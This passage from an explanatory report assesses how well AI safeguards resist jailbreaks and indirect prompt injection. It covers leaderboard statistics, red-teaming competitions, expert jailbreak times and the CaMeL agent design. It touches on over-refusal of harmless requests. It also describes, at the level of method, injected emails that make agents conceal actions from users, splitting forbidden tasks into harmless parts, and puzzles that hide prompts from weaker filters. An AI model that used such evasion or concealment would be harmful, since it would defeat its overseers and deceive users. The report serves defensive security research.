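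FAR.AI derives the floor of about $14,000 from the absence of successes, at 95% confidence. The floor is $14,200 for every model and domain where the random search found nothing, including Grok 4.5 in biology, so it can't show whether Fable 5 would cost $15,000 or $15 million to break.

FAR.AI's automated judge probably made the models look safer than they were. Timm and colleagues compared it with human labels on 600 answers. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the real successes. If those rates applied evenly, a jailbreak that truly worked on a share $t$ of requests would get a measured score of

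$$0.764\,t + 0.023\,(1-t),$$

and $t$ would have to be about 0.98 for the score to reach 75%. In biology the judge missed a third of the real successes, so even a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67%. The misses can't be that evenly spread, because FAR.AI did find ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the earlier Grok 4.3. Still, finding none for Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence than it seems. The judge's miss rate on Claude and GPT models is unknown, since the 200 answers from those models that people checked contained no real successes.

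The results also don't show how many harmless requests each model refused. In July, Fable 5 still had the very strict biology guard from its launch, and a guard that strict is hard to jailbreak even without skilful training. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index, launched on 1 December, that avoids this problem by scoring models on both harmful requests and harmless ones about the same subjects. So far, it too uses only common attack techniques.

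FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target through repeated queries, because running them for so many combinations would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop working. The leaderboard therefore tests new combinations of mostly known techniques, which makes it one of the easier tests of a defence. A model that fails lacks protections that its competitors already have. FAR.AI itself calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health", so passing shows only that a model has met a minimum.

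Newer models have since replaced all four. The November 2026 results in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* give the chance that one attempt at a single-turn or multi-turn jailbreak succeeds. For chemical weapons, the rate was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%. The nonzero rates for OpenAI's model are compatible with FAR.AI's earlier zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, because Gray Swan counts any single success, while FAR.AI counted only techniques that worked on most of a domain.

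### What zero successes in 1,000 trials leaves open

FAR.AI's random search found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in 1,000 combinations. Suppose a share $p$ of all the possible combinations would work. The chance of drawing 1,000 at random and missing every one is $(1-p)^{1000}$. The largest $p$ that remains plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.003.$$

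The statistical shortcut for this is the rule of three. After $n$ trials with no success, the true success rate could still be about $3/n$, which is 0.3% here. At that rate, 300,000 out of 100 million combinations would work.

More random testing reduces this number slowly. After ten times as many trials with no success, up to 30,000 combinations could still work. The judge also misses some successful attacks, so some of the 1,000 trials may have worked undetected, which raises the limit further.

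The figure of 300,000 is an upper limit, and the true number of working combinations may be zero. If some do exist, many might share one trick that a single repair would stop. But attackers don't choose combinations at random. The 500 expert-guided attempts concentrated on the combinations most likely to work, so their failure against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is better evidence of strength than 500 more random failures would be, though one person made all the expert-guided attempts.

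### People against 13 models

A public competition can supply new and adaptive attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Gray Swan ran with AI companies and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded.

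The attacker controlled one piece of text the agent would read, such as an email or a code comment. The attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all cases, hide this from the user. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and a successful attack makes the agent mark an email about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether its final answer revealed the attack.

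Every model failed against some attacks. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could try an attack, read the agent's response and submit only the promising attacks for judging, so the overall success rate was higher for submissions (12.8%) than for attempts (3.2%).

Dziemian and colleagues gave attackers more information than most would have in practice, including the whole conversation and the exact action to aim for. Most of the models also ran without extended reasoning. Both choices probably raised the success rates. Requiring attacks to be concealed lowered them, since an attack that did its damage but left a trace in the answer usually didn't count.

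Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks from the competition as a fixed benchmark, and gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open models. A company can train on those attacks, and its models could then score well on the benchmark without resisting new attacks. Gray Swan plans regular competitions with new scenarios partly for this reason.

Gray Swan has since run much larger events. In a contest from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

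Competitions to attack agents also need more skill than the early ones about chatbots. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking models. According to Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models. In October the company started a contest on indirect injection with $300,000 in prizes, paid for by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. If skilled attackers become scarce, a low success rate in a contest could be partly due to less skilled entrants.

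### Which part of the system stopped the attack

A test can also overrate a guard by crediting it with stopping attacks that it let through and the model behind it refused. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a platform that distinguishes attacks blocked by the guard from those refused by the model. It can run any attack program against any defence program, using a shared target model. The target holds fake account numbers and codes, so the judge can check an apparent leak against a list of them and recognise one that the model made up.

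When the defence blocks an attack, the platform still runs the attack on the target and scores the answer without delivering it. The score shows whether the attack would have succeeded without the defence.

In one run of thirty rounds, a very simple filter had a perfect record even though it blocked nothing, because the target model refused all thirty attacks by itself. Shen and colleagues therefore also report an attributed defence rate, which counts only the rounds in which the defence blocked the attack or changed the answer, and which was zero for this filter.

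The target model made more difference than the defence. With the simple filter, 70% of attacks succeeded against Ministral 3B, a small model. With the same filter and attacker, none succeeded against a target that was probably Gemini 2.5 Pro. (The platform hadn't recorded which model it was using, so Shen and colleagues inferred it from request logs.) When a three-stage classifier guarded Ministral 3B instead, no attack succeeded in thirty rounds. A weak target is therefore better for comparing defences, because a strong one hides the differences between them.

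The experiment is small, with one main attacker and few repeated runs. By the same calculation as for FAR.AI's search, zero successes in thirty rounds is still consistent with a true success rate of nearly 10%. Results also varied widely between repeated runs, with success rates of 20%, 0% and 20% in three runs against the same filter and target. If each round independently had the average 13.3% chance of success, only about 1.4% of thirty-round runs would have no successes. The rounds may well influence each other, because the attacker receives hints from earlier rounds and an early success can lead to more, but three runs are too few to be sure.

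### A low success rate over many attempts

Even the 0.05% success rate of GPT-Red's direct injections against GPT-5.6 could add up over many attempts. If every attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 would be

$$1-(1-0.0005)^{1000} \approx 0.39.$$

At about 6,000 attempts, the chance would reach 95%. An automated attacker can make that many cheaply.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the true chance could be much lower or much higher than 39%. It will be lower if the successes are concentrated in a few scenarios. Suppose attacks always succeed in one scenario in 2,000 and never in the others. The average success rate is still 0.05%, but someone who picks a scenario at random and attacks it 1,000 times has only a 0.05% chance of success, because repetition doesn't help. Sending near-copies of a failed attack also adds little, since the model will probably refuse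 them for the same reason.

The chance of at least one success will be higher if the attacker learns what the model responds to. Suppose the success rate starts at 0.05% and doubles after every 200 attempts. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is then about 96%.

Attackers also differ in skill and persistence. In Gray Swan's November contest, the average participant made more than 1,200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, a person who made only 100 would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once, but only 26% of participants ever succeeded. Many of the others probably gave up after a few tries, but skill matters too. Dziemian and colleagues think a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on their results. A company that expects a determined expert to attack its model can't rely on a success rate averaged over thousands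 of casual participants.

A tester can avoid these assumptions by attacking the same scenario many times and reporting how often the defence has failed after 1, 10, 100 and more attempts. Anthropic reported such figures for Claude Opus 4.6 after one attempt and after 200. The attacker has to be free to revise the attack between attempts, or the test will measure only how often the model gives a different answer to the same text.

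## Whether defence keeps pace with attack

A test against an adaptive attacker measures one defence at one point in time. Whether defence keeps pace with attack depends on how the results of such tests change as both sides improve. A developer who fixes every reported attack can still fall behind if each new attack takes less work to find than the last.

### Measuring the pace

Four measurements would help to settle the question:

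- how often the best current attacker succeeds against the best current defender
- how much money or expert time it takes to find a working attack
- how long a fix takes, compared with how long attackers then need to find the next attack
- what share of new attack families a defence blocks without retraining

GPT-Red has had less success against each new OpenAI model, but OpenAI trains those models on GPT-Red's attacks, so other attackers provide a better test. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had four private red-teaming organisations attack the model with its safeguards running. Unlike ordinary users, these organisations could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which cover how much forbidden help an attack unlocks and how much it degrades the model's abilities. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks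 that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added mitigations. This made OpenAI the most successful attacker in the comparison, and it could also read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies.

The third measurement needs a little arithmetic. Suppose attackers need $B$ days to break a defence, the developer needs $F$ days to discover and fix the break, and the cycle then repeats. The share of the time during which a working attack exists is

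$$\frac{F}{F+B}.$$

If a break takes one day of work and a fix takes 18 days (the length of the export controls on Fable 5), an attack is available 95% of the time. With a one-day fix, the figure is still 50%. To bring it down to 10% with one-day fixes, the developer would have to make each break take nine days. The formula underestimates how often an attack is available, because real attackers don't wait for one fix before they start on the next attack.

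There is less evidence on the fourth measurement. Sangfor's guard did poorly on a new attack family until it had trained on that family. Astra's results look better. It refused between 91.5% and 98.3% of OpenAI's fixed jailbreaks, depending on the subject. Half the prompts on each subject came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had kept out of training. OpenAI doesn't score that half separately, but even if it contained all the failures, Astra refused at least 83% of that attacker's prompts on every subject. The attacker could still have used familiar techniques, so this isn't quite a test on new families.

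### How long experts need

The most useful public figures on how long experts take to jailbreak a model come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), whose red team has worked with several leading developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both. The first system took them 10 minutes because a publicly known weakness still worked. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new technique.

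That increase is real progress, but it was measured on two systems and on one of the most heavily defended subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the institute, Xander Davies says that one model took about five hours to break on biology and about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Recent models from different companies took from 30 minutes to five hours. Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough metric".

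In April 2026, OpenAI reported that UK AISI had developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 with six hours of expert work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including in long agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking the final version. For GPT-5.6, the security vendor Penligent reports from OpenAI's system card that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated those attacks, but UK AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

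These numbers are not directly comparable, so they don't show that progress stopped at seven hours. Biology and cybersecurity are different problems, since far more people have legitimate reasons to ask for exploits than for pathogens. The attackers also changed. Davies says that his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress, and in February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If experts with better tools still need six hours, the defence has improved too and the two sides have kept pace with each other, though experts can still break the model within a day.

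The cost of an attack also depends heavily on who carries it out. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol with its fixed techniques, and it put the cost of finding one by random search above $14,000. UK AISI needed six hours of an expert's time to find one for GPT-5.5, which would cost $3,000 even at $500 an hour. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* acknowledges that FAR.AI's headline prices assume a low-effort attacker, so the two estimates don't conflict. An expert learns from each failure, which random search can't do. But there are few such experts, and UK AISI thinks a novice would need far longer.

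### The gap in capability

More capable models can recognise manipulation better, but they also make better attackers. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied this with more than 600 pairs of attacker and target in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They fine-tuned 22 open models not to refuse requests, then used them to attack 29 targets with four published methods. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, and a request counted as a success if any attempt worked.

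To measure general ability, the researchers used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models. They found that success depended mainly on the gap between the two models:

$$\delta = \operatorname{logit}(a) - \operatorname{logit}(t), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Here $a$ is the attacker's exam score and $t$ is the target's, both as fractions. The logit stretches the ends of the scale, so moving from 95% to 98% counts for more than moving from 50% to 53%. If $s$ is the attack success rate, the fitted curve is

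$$\operatorname{logit}(s) = k\,\delta + b,$$

with median values of $k = 1.73$ and $b = -0.79$ across most of the targets. An attacker exactly as capable as its target has $\delta = 0$ and succeeds on about 31% of requests.

The curve implies that a defence can weaken even if nobody changes it. Against a target that scores 80%, an attacker that scores 60% should succeed on about 8% of requests, one that scores 80% on about 31%, and one that scores 90% on about 65%. Each time someone releases a stronger open model, the models already in use face a stronger attacker. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting deployed systems after such a release.

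The curve also implies that an attacker who doesn't improve will succeed less often as targets become more capable. Panfilov and colleagues use an exam score of 89.8% to represent a human red-teamer. On their curve, that person would succeed on about 64% of requests against a target scoring 80%, but only 11% against one scoring 95%. They conclude that people will become less effective at red-teaming as models overtake them.

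This forecast is much less certain than the measurements behind it. Exam scores are a questionable measure of jailbreaking skill, and the study found that attackers' success correlated more strongly with their scores on the social-science parts of the exam than on the technical parts. Human attackers also use what they learn from one request in the next, which the four automated methods don't do. In 2026, UK AISI's experts were still breaking much newer models when given hours to work instead of 25 attempts.

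Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that training a model specifically to attack could also break the pattern. GPT-Red seems to be an example, since it attacked a coding agent more successfully than GPT-5.5, a strong general model, did.

Training the defender can also create exceptions to this pattern. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than expected from their exam scores. Llama 2 models were known for refusing harmless requests, and Llama 3 8B seems to have had adversarial training. Later Llama models followed the trend.

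UK AISI found much less benefit from capability. Models' scores on GPQA, a test of hard science questions, accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attacks from a public competition. The institute attributes strong safeguards mostly to the effort companies put into them. The two findings are compatible because Panfilov and colleagues tested models ranging from one with a billion parameters to OpenAI's o3, a range wide enough for differences in ability to outweigh other factors. Leading models are closer in ability, so differences in safety work probably matter more among them. Greater capability can even weaken a defence, for instance when the main model understands an encoding that a weaker monitor can't read.

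Extra computing power also helps both sides, though perhaps not equally. Panfilov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, which found that attackers gained more from extra computing power than defenders gained by using it for adversarial training. Howe and colleagues thought larger models might reverse this in the long run.

### Advantages on each side

A defender has to stop every attempt, because an attacker needs only one success. Attackers can also choose their attacks after the defence is fixed, as Nasr and colleagues did when they broke 12 published defences.

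Attackers can also choose their target. If several models can all do a harmful task, and breaking model $i$ costs $c_i$, the attacker pays only

$$\min_i c_i.$$

In FAR.AI's July 2026 tests, the cost of jailbreaking a model ranged from $58 to more than $14,000. For any task all four models could do, an attacker could choose the cheapest one to jailbreak, so better safeguards on Claude Fable 5 wouldn't have changed the attacker's cost. But some tasks require a more capable model. OpenAI classes Astra as its first model able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Someone who needs that ability can't get it by jailbreaking a much weaker model, so the best models' safeguards matter most for tasks only those models can do.

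The developer has advantages too. It can attack its model privately for months, read the reasoning behind each refusal, and train on whatever it finds. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours (measured in A100 processors) on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, or about 80 years on one processor. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI research agents now devise attack algorithms that outperform published ones. A developer can run such agents against its own models before release. Despite OpenAI's searches, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a later one that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

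Hosting the model gives the developer further control. Suppose an attack works once in 2,000 attempts, and the developer bans an account after 20 suspicious attempts. On average, the attacker will use up 100 accounts before succeeding. For accounts it considers high-risk but has not banned, OpenAI can also make Astra refuse most of the dual-use security work it would normally do. A persistent attacker then faces a stricter model, while the model stays the same for other users.

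These controls work better against jailbreaks than against indirect prompt injections. Someone who hides an instruction in a web page has no account to ban, and the queries come from the victim. The attacker does get less information, though, because they rarely learn why a planted instruction failed. Monitoring also has gaps, because OpenAI can't link some API requests to the same conversation and a user can spread an attack over many accounts.

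### When anyone can download the model

A company that releases a model's parameters gives up nearly all of these advantages. Users can run the model without any classifier and query it as often as they like, and the company can't ban them or repair their copies. They can also easily remove the model's trained refusals. Panfilov and colleagues did this to all 22 models they used as attackers, as routine preparation for their experiment.

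Many open models resist misuse less than closed ones even before anyone modifies them. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a test that Scale AI ran on six models in September 2026, using 1,849 human-written prompts. The worst performer, an open-weight model, gave actionable help with cyberattacks in 44% of cases. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%. Scale AI sells red-teaming and used a language model as the judge, but judging errors are unlikely to explain a gap this large. The test sent single messages to the models as released, so the 44% understates how much help someone could get by first removing the model's refusals.

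Open models also limit how long the safeguards on closed models are useful. In late 2025, UK AISI estimated that open models were four months behind closed ones on a general index of ability and up to eight months behind on long tasks. Astra came out in September 2026, so if that lag still holds, an open model could match it between January and May 2027. An attacker could then get similar help without facing Astra's safeguards.

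One protection that might survive release is leaving certain dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. UK AISI describes early evidence that this can remove harmful abilities and preserve harmless ones, but says it isn't yet clear how precise or effective the method is. It seems more promising for specialised knowledge about weapons than for hacking, which relies on the same skills as ordinary programming.

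### Could a filter ever be complete?

Two theoretical arguments suggest that some attacks will always get through. The first, made by Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues in *LLM Censorship* (2023), is that a user can divide a forbidden task into permitted questions and combine the answers outside the model. A fraudster might ask separately for a polite letter from a bank, a web form and a program for sending email to a list. Each request has ordinary uses, so a filter that judges each one alone must either allow all three, and so allow the fraud, or block something that honest people need.

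The argument is sound, but it rests on three assumptions. First, the task has to divide into pieces that are harmless on their own. Some tasks have a central step with no innocent use, and a filter can block that step. Second, the attacker has to know how to divide the task and reassemble the answers, which takes much of the expertise that a novice hoped to get from the model. Third, the filter has to assess the pieces separately. Oathout and colleagues score whole conversations for this reason, so three partial answers that add up to a working tool count as a failure. OpenAI's threat model for Astra also includes harmless-looking steps spread across sessions, accounts and products. Linking those steps is much harder, particularly if the attacker sends them to different companies. The argument therefore holds up well for a skilled attacker with a divisible task.

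In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use cryptography to study filters that have less computing power than the model they protect, as nearly all filters do. An attacker can hide a harmful prompt in a time-lock puzzle, a message that takes a set amount of computation to open, so that the model can read it but the filter can't. Ball and colleagues prove that, under standard kinds of cryptographic assumption, no efficient filter can tell such prompts from harmless ones for some models. They also describe a setting in which filtering the model's output is infeasible.

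The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that today's products are among them. For the attack to work, a deployed model would have to solve the puzzle reliably and then comply with the hidden request, although its safety training applies to that request too. The theorem also concerns filters outside the model. Anthropic's linear probe reads the model's activations, so it could in principle react after the model has worked out what the message means. Although the proof doesn't show that safeguards sharing the model's own computation will work, it is a good reason to prefer them to small separate filters.

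Neither argument establishes how much effort an attack requires. A filter that in theory misses some harmful prompts could still make them so hard to find that very few attackers succeed.

### Raising the attacker's cost

Developers mostly aim to make successful attacks hard to find, rather than to rule them out. OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model based on deep learning, and tries to make finding one take considerable time and effort.

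A high price for a jailbreak is enough to deter many kinds of misuse. A spammer who expects to earn $500 won't spend $14,000 on one. Long projects also give the defender more chances to catch the attacker. OpenAI's plan for guarding against biological weapons assumes that an attacker would need repeated help with problems at many stages, so bypassing one safeguard wouldn't be decisive. If a project needs 50 forbidden answers and each carries an independent 5% risk of a ban, the chance of getting all 50 without a ban is about 8%. But the risks may not be independent, because a jailbreak that hides one request from the monitor may also hide the other 49.

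Making attacks hard to discover is also a fragile defence because only the first attacker has to discover them. Once somebody publishes a technique, others can use it with little effort until the developer blocks it. The ten-minute break in UK AISI's comparison used a technique that was already public. Making attacks hard to discover therefore gives lasting protection only if the developer also fixes leaked attacks quickly.

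Even a temporary barrier can be valuable if defenders use the extra time. UK AISI describes an "adaptation buffer", the period after defenders know about a dangerous ability and before attackers can use it cheaply. During that period, software companies can use the most capable models to find and repair their own flaws, and governments can prepare. A delay of several months is useful for patching widely used software, but probably less useful for hospital equipment that goes years between updates.

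Safeguards that make attacks harder can also inconvenience other users. SecureBio, an organisation that tested Astra's biology safeguards, found that the safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it wanted the model to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests that the safeguards did not allow also rose, from 1% to 4.7%, so part of the improvement may come from greater caution.

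### Limiting what an agent can do

Developers can restrict what an agent is able to do, whatever it reads, instead of trying to counter cleverly worded attacks. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) built such a system, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It extends the principle behind David C's rule about privileges but lets the agent keep its tools.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. CaMeL handles the request in four stages:

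1. One language model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: find the meeting notes, extract Bob's address and the document's name, fetch the document and send it.
2. A second language model reads the notes and extracts the two facts. It has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the notes can't make it send anything.
3. An ordinary interpreter runs the program and keeps a record of where each piece of data came from and who may see it.
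4. Before each action, the interpreter checks this record against a security policy. If the address came from an untrusted note and its owner has no right to see the document, the interpreter stops the email or asks the user.

An injected instruction can still corrupt the address that the second model extracts, but it can't add a step to the program or get a document past a policy that forbids sending it. Ordinary code enforces both limits, so they don't weaken when someone builds a better attacker model, whereas an adversarially trained agent has no such guarantee.

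The guarantee makes the agent somewhat less useful. In the revised version of the paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Some tasks don't fit the design at all. If a user says "do whatever this email asks", the first model can't write the program without reading the email, which the design forbids. Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies. If they are too strict, the system will keep asking for permission, and users tend to approve repeated requests without reading them.

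CaMeL controls actions, so it can't ensure that the text an agent produces is true. A hidden instruction in a product review could still make the second model write a misleading summary, and the interpreter would pass it on because showing a summary to the user breaks no rule. CaMeL also doesn't protect against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker and the harm is the forbidden text itself. For those, developers still depend on trained refusals, classifiers and monitoring, and have to keep updating them as attackers improve.
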